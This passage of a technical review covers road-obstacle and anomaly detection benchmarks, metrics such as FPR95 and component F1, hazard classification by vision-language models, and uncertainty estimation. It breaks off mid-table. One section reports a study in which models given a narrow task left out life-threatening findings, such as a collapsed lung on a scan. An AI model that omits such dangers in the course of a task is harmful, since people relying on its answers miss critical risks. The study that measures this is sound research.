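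The newest of these datasets uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records the scene as 3D points. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first public, densely labeled lidar dataset for road anomalies. It has 72 driving sequences with matching camera images. Some anomalies occurred naturally in traffic, and researchers placed others in the scene, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

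### From pixel scores to detected objects

Pixel-level tests pool the pixels of all test images and treat those belonging to unknown objects as targets, so FPR95 is a share of ordinary pixels, not of objects. The other common measure is average precision, which papers in this field often call AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve).

Large obstacles dominate both measures. Suppose a test set contains a nearby pallet that covers 19,000 pixels and ten distant bricks that cover 100 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole pallet and none of the bricks has detected 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects.

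Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label. For a true obstacle k, let K̂ be all the predicted components that touch it, taken together, and let A be the pixels of other true obstacles. The overlap is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂| / |(k ∪ K̂) \ A|

The obstacle counts as found if this value exceeds a limit τ. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that lie on true obstacles is τ or less. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

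F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and the reported figure is the average over limits from 0.25 to 0.75.

Grouping pixels into predicted components requires a threshold on their scores. By default, the benchmark uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the labelled test images, then discards predicted components smaller than a minimum size, which is 50 pixels on the obstacle track. Shoeb and colleagues object that developers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to choose a threshold this way, and that some methods do well only within a narrow range of thresholds.

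### Scoring each pixel

The oldest design uses an ordinary segmentation network to score how unfamiliar each pixel is. The network outputs a set of logits for each pixel, a formula such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) turns each set into a score, and a threshold on the scores determines which regions are flagged.

On RoadObstacle21, MSP reached an AUPRC of only 15.7%, with an FPR95 of 16.6%, partly because networks are also uncertain about familiar pixels. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors often confuse rare known classes with unknown objects. Pixels of the same class also vary widely, since a "car" pixel can show a windscreen, a door or a tyre.

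New road surfaces cause another kind of false alarm. Chan and colleagues tested one method that estimates the density of the network's features and flags pixels where the density is low. Its AUPRC was 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, whose camera and setting match Cityscapes, but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to the variety of road surfaces in the newer images, a covariate shift that the detector flags as a new object.

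Outlier exposure helped much more than the choice of formula. A version called maximized entropy raised AUPRC on RoadObstacle21 to 85.1% and cut FPR95 to 0.8%. It takes its outliers from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. But when Shoeb and colleagues repeated the training, segmentation of the known classes became slightly worse, with average overlap with the true regions falling by 1.6 percentage points. These classes include pedestrians and cars, which a vehicle meets far more often than lost cargo.

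Another family of methods generates a new image of the scene from the predicted labels and flags places where it differs from the original. If the network labelled a crate as road, the generated image shows bare road in its place. These methods need no unknown objects for training, but the extra steps make them slow.

### One crate in one image

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph in which UEM, a leading pixel-level method, gives an unknown object high scores. Even so, a threshold set too low produces a fragmented result with several false alarms, and one set too high misses the object.

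The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 810,000 pixels of ordinary road, roughly the average share in RoadObstacle21. A crate on the road covers 2,000 pixels, also close to the average obstacle size. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 1,900 of the crate's pixels but misses a shaded band across the middle, so the crate appears as two pieces. It also flags 0.1% of the road, or 810 pixels, in eight thin strips along the kerb and the edges of a shadow.

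This result is excellent by the pixel measures, with 95% of the crate's pixels detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The component measure counts one obstacle found and eight false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.2. It doesn't penalise splitting the crate in two, because it joins all predicted pieces that touch the crate before measuring the overlap. A planner that receives the two pieces may still treat them as separate objects with a gap between them.

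Raising the threshold to 0.8 might remove all eight strips but leave only 600 of the crate's pixels. The overlap is then 0.3, so the crate counts as found when τ is 0.25 and as missed when τ is 0.5. No threshold on this score outlines the crate cleanly without false alarms. The strips lie along edges because segmentation networks are usually least certain there, as *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

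### Marking regions that match no known class

Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former first divide the image into regions and then classify each region as a whole. The network produces N masks. Mask i gives every pixel a value m_i between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the region, and the network assigns the mask a probability p_i(k) for each known class k. An extra "void" class takes masks that match none of them. The support for class k at a given pixel is

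q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) m_i

The method RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up this support over the known classes and reverses the sign:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

The tanh function limits how much any one class can contribute. A high score, close to zero, means no known class has much support.

For a pixel of bare road, the road mask might have a value of 0.98 and a 97% probability of being road. The support is then 0.95 and the score is −0.74. For a pixel on a crate, the road mask might have a value of only 0.05, which gives a score of about −0.05 and marks the pixel as unfamiliar. If the network detects the crate as a region and assigns it to "void", the score stays near zero. But if it classifies that region as a car with 90% probability, the score falls to about −0.76 and the crate looks as familiar as the road.

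Deciding region by region should reduce false alarms at edges. However, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues argue that these networks learn to outline only the known classes, so an unknown object appears as the pixels that no known mask covers, and its outline can be incomplete. RbA's results fit that argument. In the 2025 review it has the best AUPRC on RoadObstacle21, 95.1%, but a mean F1 of only 57.4%. UNO, another method built on Mask2Former, trains an additional class on sample outliers and combines that class's probability with the network's uncertainty. Its AUPRC is slightly lower (93.2%), but its F1 is 77.7%.

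Both methods use a version of the network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Detecting every object, then removing the familiar ones

DetSeg, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts with objects instead of pixels:

1. A detector that is not limited to the known classes draws a box around every object it finds.
2. The system deletes the boxes that contain familiar objects.
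3. The remaining boxes serve one of two purposes. In one variant they help to remove false alarms from the output of an existing pixel method. In the other, a segmentation model outlines the object in each box, which avoids the search for a pixel threshold.
4. A matching step compares objects between video frames and smooths out abrupt changes in the predictions.

Zhu and colleagues report that DetSeg reduced the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%, though the typical reduction was smaller. DetSeg may miss an object if the first step draws no box around it, and the second step will delete an unknown object that the system mistakes for a familiar one.

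Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues built a related system on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which its developers trained on over a billion outlines from 11 million images. SAM receives a regular grid of points and outlines the segment at each point. The system then compares each segment's features with 10,000 examples of free road and 10,000 examples of obstacles recorded from a test vehicle. A segment counts as an obstacle if the five most similar obstacle examples are, on average, at least as close to it as the five most similar road examples. In the table below, LR (likelihood ratio) refers to this method.

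### Results in 2025

These scores come from the tables in the review by Shoeb and colleagues. All are percentages, and a lower FPR95 is better.

| Test set | Method | Sample outliers in training | AUPRC | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | MSP (pixels) | No | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA (masks) | No | 87.9 | 3.33 | 50.4 |
| RoadObstacle21 | RbA (masks) | Yes | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |
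| RoadObstacle21 | UNO (masks) | Yes | 93.2 | 0.16 | 77.7 |
| RoadObstacle21 | LR (segments) | Yes | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | MSP (pixels) | No | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | PixOOD (pixels) | No | 85.1 | 4.46 | 44.4 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | RbA (masks) | Yes | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | LR (segments) | Yes | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |

The review omits NFlowJS. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues list its AUPRC as 89.3% and its FPR95 as 0.65% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, both better than any result in the table for that set. On RoadAnomaly21, the best mean F1 that Zhao and colleagues report is 60.9%, from a mask-based method called EAM. The best FPR95 they report is 1.04%, from S2M, which uses SAM.

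Small differences in F1 mean little. The review reports a mean F1 of 43.3% for UEM on RoadObstacle21, while Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues report 67.2% on the same images. The two AUPRC values are almost the same, so a different threshold could explain the gap.

Pixel scores on RoadObstacle21 can fairly be called saturated, as Shoeb and colleagues' review describes the existing datasets, but scores for separate objects cannot. OoDIS scores object outlines by average precision over increasingly strict requirements for overlap. UGainS, the best of the three methods that Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues tested, scored 25.2%, or 42.8% when the predicted and true outlines had to share at least half their combined area. UGainS finds suspicious points with RbA, which has one of the strongest pixel scores in the table, and outlines the objects there with SAM.

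Early lidar results were also weak. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 90.9% on the validation set of Spotting the Unexpected, but an average precision of only 6.9% and an FPR95 of 37.3%. The AUROC looks much better than the average precision because anomalous points are very rare in these scans.

### Small, distant and partly hidden objects

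On OoDIS, UGainS had an average precision of 34.4% for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 8.5% for smaller ones. Mask2Anomaly, which doesn't use SAM, had 30.3% and 1.3% for the same two groups. Even with up to 100 proposed boxes per image, UGainS had an average recall of 41%, and Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues conclude that most objects remain overlooked. But some of those objects probably got a box, because the average includes overlap requirements as strict as 95%.

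Methods that start with segments can still miss small obstacles. SAM can miss one that lies between the points of its grid, and the LR method then counts it as free road. This happened to more than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound-NoKnown, so no threshold could reach the 95% target, and the method's FPR95 in the table is 100%. Using more points only where another network is uncertain would miss the obstacles that this network confidently labels as road. According to Zhao and colleagues, S2M can also overlook very small obstacles.

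Objects that look small in an image are often far away, and distance determines whether the car can stop. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 97 metres to stop. At that distance, a box 30 centimetres wide and high covers about 6 by 6 pixels in an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. RoadObstacle21 ignores predictions smaller than 50 pixels, a limit that Chan and colleagues based on the smallest obstacles in the data. A good score on that track is therefore no evidence that a car would detect such a box in time. OoDIS counts objects as small as 10 pixels.

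There is hardly any evidence on partly hidden objects. In RoadObstacle21, road surrounds every obstacle. Shoeb and colleagues write that datasets do not yet cover occlusion or moving unknown objects, mainly because of safety requirements during recording. The published scores therefore include no miss rate for a crate half hidden behind a parked car or an animal that runs out between parked cars.

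### From FPR95 to false alarms per kilometre

RbA's FPR95 of 0.08% on RoadObstacle21 amounts to around 650 false pixels in an average image, which has about 810,000 pixels of ordinary road. If these false pixels form patches of 100 pixels, there are six or seven false alarms per image. A car that judges one new image for every 50 metres of road would then raise about 130 false alarms per kilometre, assuming its images resemble the benchmark's. If the false pixels form a single patch in each image, it would raise 20. FPR95 does not indicate which figure is closer to the truth, because it counts pixels and not patches.

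Chan and colleagues counted patches for the methods they tested. At the threshold with the best pixel-level F1, maximized entropy raised 158 false alarms in 327 images, about one in every two images, or ten per kilometre on the same assumptions. At that threshold, with τ at 0.5, it also missed 177 of the 388 obstacles. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels would wrongly flag about 6,500 pixels per image.

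Real roads also have far fewer obstacles than the benchmark, which averages more than one per image. On a road with one obstacle every 100 kilometres, ten false alarms per kilometre would mean a thousand false alarms for each obstacle.

### Harm, time and familiar outliers

Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee, because the images represent only a small part of what can appear on a road. The scores also don't reflect how much harm an obstacle could do. Missing a stuffed toy lowers the F1 on RoadObstacle21 as much as missing a tree stump. An animal beside the road that is about to cross doesn't affect the score, because the obstacle track excludes everything beyond the road. Shoeb and colleagues add that an animal requires a different response from lost cargo, and they found little research on how these detections affect a car's planning.

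The camera benchmarks score each image separately, but a car's camera records the same obstacle many times as the car approaches. If a detector misses 46% of obstacles in any one image and its errors are independent, it misses only 2% of them in five images in a row. But consecutive frames show nearly the same view, so the errors will tend to repeat. The true figure could be anywhere between 2% and 46%, and only tests on sequences can narrow that range. DetSeg's matching step and the sequences in Spotting the Unexpected are progress toward such tests.

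These benchmarks count an object as unknown if it is outside the Cityscapes classes, even if the detector was trained on similar objects. Sample outliers cut RbA's FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 from 3.33% to 0.08%, but they usually come from COCO or a similar collection, and the headline scores do not separate test objects that resemble those outliers from objects that don't. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection. PixOOD uses no sample outliers and still reaches an FPR95 of 0.30% on RoadObstacle21, but it relies on features from DINOv2, whose pretraining may well have included objects like those in the test.

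## Experiments that separate danger from unfamiliarity

A detector scores well on the road benchmarks by finding unknown objects, whether or not they are dangerous. To test whether a classifier responds to danger itself, an experiment has to vary danger and unfamiliarity separately, or at least compare dangerous scenes with similar-looking harmless ones.

### Asking about hazards and anomalies separately

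Indukuri and colleagues built their 610 images to cover all four combinations of hazard and anomaly. They collected pictures of construction sites, natural disasters, weapons and other subjects from public datasets, turned them into text descriptions and generated new images from those. Of the new images, 213 were neither hazardous nor anomalous, 113 were only anomalous, 111 were only hazardous and 173 were both. For the tests, they reduced the larger classes to make all four the same size.

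The researchers tested six vision-language models: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and three models from Mistral. Each model read definitions of "hazard" and "anomaly" and then gave a separate yes-or-no answer for each. They used three styles of prompt. The zero-shot prompt told the model to identify concrete sources of immediate harm and to assess separately whether anything was out of place. The few-shot prompt showed the model four example images, one from each class, with the correct answers. The chain-of-thought prompt took the model through the two questions in separate steps before asking for a final answer.

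The best F1 for hazards was 0.85, which both Gemini models and GPT-4.1 reached with the few-shot prompt. For anomalies, the better results were around 0.7, with a maximum of 0.74. Each label applied to half the images, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67. Mistral's Ministral 14B had exactly that score for anomalies with the chain-of-thought prompt, and it was calling nearly every image anomalous. It flagged 97% of the real anomalies, but only 51% of the images it flagged were anomalous.

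For hazards, the models had high recall (they flagged most of the hazards) but lower precision. Since hazardous and harmless images were equally common, recall R and precision P also determine the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = R × (1 − P) / P

GPT-4.1 with the chain-of-thought prompt had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.71, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 40%. The same calculation for three of the models gives these approximate rates:

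| Model | Zero-shot: misses / false alarms | Few-shot: misses / false alarms | Chain-of-thought: misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 7% / 44% | 17% / 28% | 1% / 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% / 27% | 12% / 19% | 4% / 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% / 43% | 10% / 23% | 3% / 40% |

The prompt changed the error rates at least as much as the choice of model did. Prompting the models to work through the questions in steps nearly eliminated misses but led them to flag between a third and two thirds of the harmless images. Including four examples in the prompt reduced the false alarms but brought back some of the misses. This looks like a change in the threshold for flagging an image. The text common to all the prompts probably sets a low threshold, because it describes the task as inspecting an environment "to help first responders".

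Indukuri and colleagues prefer false alarms to misses, which is reasonable when half the scenes are hazardous. If one scene in a hundred were hazardous, only about 4% of GPT-4.1's alerts would be correct, even with the few-shot prompt.

They also report a joint error, the share of all hazard and anomaly labels that a model got wrong. The lowest was 0.23, for Gemini 3 Flash with the few-shot prompt. The precision and recall values imply that about 16% of its hazard labels and 31% of its anomaly labels were wrong, which average to the joint error. Between 31% and 47% of images must therefore have had at least one wrong label.

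Indukuri and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lies in reading the image or in judging what it shows. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a paragraph describing each image, and the models classified the paragraph instead of the image. They expected better results, but most scores fell slightly. They did not tell Gemini what the descriptions were for, so it may have left out details that mattered, and the experiment doesn't settle which step is harder.

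### Which harmless images raise false alarms

Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models often mistake anomalous images for hazardous ones. Their precision figures are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they pool the harmless images, half of which were ordinary and half anomalous. GPT-4.1's 40% false-alarm rate could mean that it flagged 80% of the harmless anomalous images and none of the ordinary ones, or 40% of each. Telling these possibilities apart would require separate false-alarm counts for ordinary and anomalous images.

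Ministral 14B flagged 66% of the harmless images with the chain-of-thought prompt. Even if it flagged every harmless anomaly, it must also have flagged about a third of the ordinary safe scenes, so mistaking unusual things for dangerous ones cannot fully explain its false alarms.

*Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) provides better evidence with a second set of images, VERI, which pairs each of 100 emergencies with a harmless scene that looks similar. People checked and refined the pairs in several rounds. The scenes cover medical emergencies, accidents and natural disasters. A model first identifies whether there is a risk and then proposes a response. Pairing prevents a model from doing well by reacting to a striking feature that both images share.

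The 2026 conference version of *Better Safe Than Sorry?* covers 17 open and commercial models and describes an "overreaction problem". In the 2025 version, Choi and colleagues found ten scenarios that every model got wrong, whatever its size. They attributed 88 to 93% of errors to models reading too much into the context.

These images are also synthetic. The supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026) describes a web search for similar real photographs, but the search produced only 25 pairs because real emergencies and harmless scenes with the same setting were hard to find. Fifteen of those pairs show accidents or unsafe behaviour, so the photographs are only a limited check on the medical and disaster scenes.

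Indukuri and colleagues ran their own prompts on VERI and counted "anomalous but not hazardous" as safe. Averaged over the models, their zero-shot prompt was more accurate (p = 0.0022) than the original prompt, which asked only for "safe" or "dangerous". This fits the idea that a model makes fewer false alarms when it has a separate label for scenes that are merely strange. However, the new prompt also added definitions and changed the instructions, so the extra label may not explain the improvement. Their few-shot prompt offered the same labels and definitions but did badly on VERI.

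A harmless scene can also resemble an emergency without being odd. In one image that models got wrong, they mistook ketchup on a person for blood. Such a stain isn't especially unfamiliar, and the error could come from its resemblance to a familiar sign of danger. If so, a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not prevent it. An experiment could separate the effects of resemblance and unfamiliarity by including harmless scenes that are strange but resemble no emergency, such as a sofa in an empty field.

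These results may not hold for other models or real scenes. Indukuri and colleagues had only about 100 images per class, labelled by a few people without safety expertise, and they call their conclusions about hazards preliminary. Leaving out the disputed images probably removed some of the hardest cases. Image generators sometimes produce distorted objects, and a model could reasonably label these as anomalies. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

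### Danger and visual change in robot models

An accident usually involves sudden movement, so a model that reacts to movement can seem to react to danger. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) examines this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study used 1,506 videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm, and measured how unusual the moment-to-moment changes in three models' internal states were.

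As the harm approached, these scores rose above their level in calm frames, mainly in the parts of the models that process images and language. But the objects in the videos were also moving and changing in appearance, and controlling for both reduced the difference to about a third of its original size. Most of the apparent sensitivity to danger was therefore a response to visible change. GR00T N1.7 was a partial exception, because the states of its language component remained unusual after the harm began, even in comparisons matched for elapsed time, visual change and type of danger.

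On the larger set of videos, all three models mostly responded first by moving towards the danger, and two of them did so on the smaller set. Their developers presumably trained them to reach for objects, so this may just be their default movement. Either way, a signal inside the network that rises near a hazard is weak evidence that the robot will avoid it.

### When the unusual object is usually the hazard

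The COOOL driving benchmark (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) uses real video instead of generated images. Its 200 dashcam recordings show hazards ranging from kangaroos and plastic bags to ordinary cars and pedestrians. Students drew a box around every object of interest in every frame. Most frames contain one to five potential hazards, and the most crowded contains 26. The recordings are for evaluation only, so entrants must build their systems from other data.

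An entry has to do three things:

1. Decide, for each frame, whether the driver has started to react to a hazard.
2. Pick out which of the boxed objects are hazards.
3. Name the hazards.

The overall score is the average of the three. Entrants receive the boxes with the video, so the benchmark does not test whether a system would have detected the object without them. The score for the second task is the number of hazards correctly picked, divided by the number of true hazards or the number of objects picked, whichever is larger. If one of four objects is a hazard, a system that picks all four scores 0.25.

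Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, describe the entry that came second among 32 teams. "Zero-shot" means that they trained no model on examples of these hazards. To pick out hazards, they ran an existing image classifier on every boxed object and counted an object as a hazard unless the classifier gave it one of a few labels expected in normal traffic. Their results on the private part of the test, whose scores entrants could not see while developing their systems, show how much each step contributed:

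| Objects counted as hazards | Score for picking hazards |
|---|---|
| The one nearest the centre of the image (the organisers' baseline) | 0.221 |
| All boxed objects | 0.355 |
| All except cars | 0.474 |
| All except those with any label on the traffic list | 0.535 |
| As above, without objects that hardly move across the image | 0.570 |

The list consisted of "pickup truck", "bus", "tank", "motorcycle" and "cloud". Picek and colleagues included "tank" and "cloud" because the classifier often gave those labels to small or dimly lit vehicles. The classifier also labelled some objects on these roads as sharks and seals, but under this rule a wrong label does no harm unless it is on the list.

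This rule tests for unfamiliarity, with ordinary traffic as the familiar set. It can never pick out a bus that pulls into the car's path, and it counts every pedestrian as a hazard, even one standing safely on the pavement. It still raised the score from 0.355 to 0.535, probably because the organisers chose recordings with rare hazards and every recording contains at least one. In such a collection, unfamiliarity predicts danger much better than it would on an average drive. A high score on the second task therefore doesn't show that a system can tell an unfamiliar danger from an unfamiliar harmless object.

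The rule also did much better on the public part of the test, scoring 0.799. Picek and colleagues had no labelled examples and used the public scores to develop their system, so the private scores are more reliable.

We learn less about danger from the other two tasks. To detect the driver's reaction, Picek and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how the whole picture moved and how the boxes grew. The combination they submitted scored 0.821. The baseline scored 0.584, which was worse than assuming that the driver had reacted from the first frame (0.688). This task supplied more than half of the entry's total, although a system can detect braking without recognising what the driver braked for. For the naming task, they used a vision-language model, Molmo, to propose likely categories, and scored 0.162, against 0.009 for the baseline. The entry averaged 0.518 overall, and the winning team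 reached 0.573.

*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to COOOL, adds clips without any incident. It combines COOOL with two other collections, DADA and Nexar, for a total of about 700 videos. A system has to estimate the time until the hazard or accident, classify each clip as "hazard", "accident" or "no incident", identify the type of hazard, determine who is involved and judge how severe any crash is. A vision-language model then turns these answers into a short written report, and human judges rank the best reports.

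Researchers can use the clips without incidents to measure false alarms on whole scenes. Some of these clips would need to contain strange but harmless objects, such as a person in costume on the pavement, to test whether a system confuses the strange with the dangerous. If they showed only ordinary traffic, a system could succeed by reacting to anything unusual.

### Learning where danger lies

Taha and colleagues designed their danger-zone detector to separate danger from unfamiliarity. As the car moves, the same cardboard box can change from harmful to harmless between frames, so its category does not predict the label.

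Taha and colleagues trained and tested the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with about 34,000 training samples from several towns and kinds of weather. The test set added 11 types of object absent from training, including a barrel, a hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag. These appeared 1,043 times inside the zone and 16,268 times outside it, so about 6% were harmful, compared with 5% of the familiar objects. A detector that treated every unfamiliar object as dangerous would have been wrong about roughly 94% of them.

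The detector was scored by average precision, and a detection counted as correct if it had the right label and its centre was close enough to the true object's. Average precision for harmful objects was 0.79 on familiar validation data. On the new test set, it was 0.74 for familiar harmful objects and 0.71 for unfamiliar ones, excluding detections that matched no real object. Counting all these unmatched detections against the unfamiliar group lowered its score to 0.65. For unfamiliar harmless objects, counting unmatched detections lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.35, because the detector often marked background as harmless objects.

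The small gap between 0.74 and 0.71 suggests that the learned relation carried over to new categories. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all the familiar harmful objects were vehicles and pedestrians, while the unfamiliar ones were all stationary items. The detector had also learned to use speed. It marked one box as harmful at 6.6 metres per second and as harmless at 1.4, although the car was closer to it in the second case. The zone reaches about 13 metres beyond the minimum safe distance at the higher speed and about 3 metres beyond it at the lower.

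But the relation itself hardly needs to be learned, because a system can calculate from an object's position, the speed and the steering angle whether the object lies in the zone. Finding the object and placing it correctly is still difficult, so the problem of novel categories becomes mostly one of localisation.

That can be a gain, because a laser sensor gets reflections from a solid object whether or not its type has a label, and finding "something solid" may be easier than deciding what it is. But the detector learned what counts as an object from the training set, and many of the 11 new types are compact, upright things like boxes and containers, which probably resemble the stationary items used in training. A loose cable or a flat sheet of metal would be a harder test. If the detector doesn't draw a box around an object, the object gets no label. Average precision does not give the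 rate of these misses for unfamiliar objects inside the zone.

Errors in position matter most near the zone's edge. The most common labelling mistake was to call an object harmful one or two frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) before it entered the zone. That mistake is a cautious one, but an error of similar size in the other direction would delay the warning.

### Dangers left out of the answer

Indukuri, Choi and their colleagues instructed the models they tested to look for danger. A general-purpose model often has a different task, and a hazard may happen to be in the scene. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether such a task stops a model from reporting a danger it can otherwise report. The inspiration was a well-known psychology experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla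 suit.

Shin's main experiment described dangers in writing instead of showing them in images. Each of 64 radiology scenarios described a lung nodule and an unrelated, potentially life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Shin gave each scenario to four models, with three different instructions. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of the models reported it when told to report only the nodule.

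In that last result, the model was just following instructions. The work-up request is more informative because it left the model free to mention anything. Shin answers the objection that the models were merely following instructions by noting that people miss the gorilla for the same reason. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the answer.

The size of the effect is less certain. Other language models judged the answers from only the first 1,500 characters, so they could have missed a later warning. When Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the danger in 19 to 20% of scenarios, about twice the original rate.

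In 36 driving scenarios, the models were asked to report on the vehicle ahead, and they mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97% of cases. Shin suggests that hazards such as a child entering the road are harder to leave out than a secondary finding on a scan. The driving instruction was also shorter and simpler than the request for a nodule work-up, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

In the image experiment, Shin placed a harmless object, either a yellow star or a faint disc, on 12 chest pictures. Two of the pictures turned out to be duplicates, and two others were not X-rays. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, but mentioned it in 96% of cases when asked to describe everything it saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54% of cases when counting and 88% when describing. This shows that the assigned task can make a model less likely to mention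 an odd object in an image. Models might mention a real hazard more often than the star, or less often if it looks less out of place.

Shin also tested three larger models in June 2026, on 24 of the radiology scenarios. GPT-5 left out the danger in every valid answer to the two narrower requests, but many of its answers were empty, and only 9 scenarios remained for the work-up comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83 to 96%, and still did so when the instructions forbade any mention of other findings. The differences did not follow size or general ability, so a developer cannot assume that a stronger model will mention a danger without being asked.

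A second model can catch some of what the first leaves out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original description and GPT-4o mini's report on the nodule, and asked it to flag any critical finding missing from the report. GPT-4o mini alone reported none of the dangers in 24 scenarios, but with the second model's check, all of them were reported. The check also produced false alerts on 3 of 24 scenarios that had no second dangerous finding. At that rate, if one scan in a hundred had such a finding, there would be about 12 false alerts for every real one, even if the second model caught every such finding.

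## Experiments on uncertainty estimates under changed conditions

A cost-based threshold gives good decisions only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and softmax probabilities are often poorly calibrated even on familiar inputs. Researchers have therefore developed ways to correct these probabilities or to estimate uncertainty separately. Developers usually tune these methods on familiar data, so a change in the weather, the sensor or the site is a harder test.

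### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. An image may be so blurred or cluttered that nobody could tell what it shows, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. More training examples would not help. The training data may also not determine how to classify an object, so that networks trained on the same data disagree about it. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind reduces it.

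One softmax output cannot separate the two, but several networks can. Li and colleagues give the usual formula, in which the entropy H measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks each give a bag a 50% probability of containing a weapon. The total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's entropy is 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement.

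### Four methods and their costs

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax step. The developer chooses the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled data held back from training. With logits of 2 and 0, a T of 2 lowers the probability of the top class from 0.88 to 0.73. The method takes almost no compute and never changes which class is most probable. It applies the same T to every input, and it does not distinguish uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by gaps in knowledge.

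In ordinary training with dropout, the software randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. With Monte Carlo dropout, the developer keeps dropout on after training, runs each image through the network many times and averages the results. Disagreement between the runs serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The network needs no extra storage, but 20 runs take 20 times the computation of one.

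To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their outputs. The training, computation and storage required all grow with the number of networks.

An evidential network needs only one run. As *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes, it outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_c for each class c. The probability of class c is α_c/S, where α_c = e_c + 1 and S is the sum of all the α values. Vacuity, defined as K/S for K classes, is meant to measure missing knowledge. If a two-class network outputs zero evidence for both classes, each probability is 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. If it outputs evidence of 49 for each class, the probabilities are the same but the vacuity is 0.02.

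It is doubtful that vacuity and similar evidential scores measure what they are named for. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that the epistemic uncertainty in these networks does not vanish with infinite training data, as it should by definition. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) traces the values largely to a penalty term in the training loss, and concludes that they can rank inputs but that their magnitudes are meaningless. Adding the evidential output can also make the classifier less accurate. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), accuracy fell drastically when the same final layers produced both the labels and the evidence, and using separate layers largely solved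 the problem.

Ensembles have the opposite weakness, because their networks can come to agree even on unfamiliar objects as the amount of familiar training data grows. Li and colleagues showed this in a related Bayesian method, using images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it was little better than a single network.

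### Calibration as images get worse

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the standard early test of calibration under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, including blur, at five levels of intensity each. The methods they tested included ensembles of ten networks and dropout with 128 runs per image.

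The table shows the expected calibration error over those 80 versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
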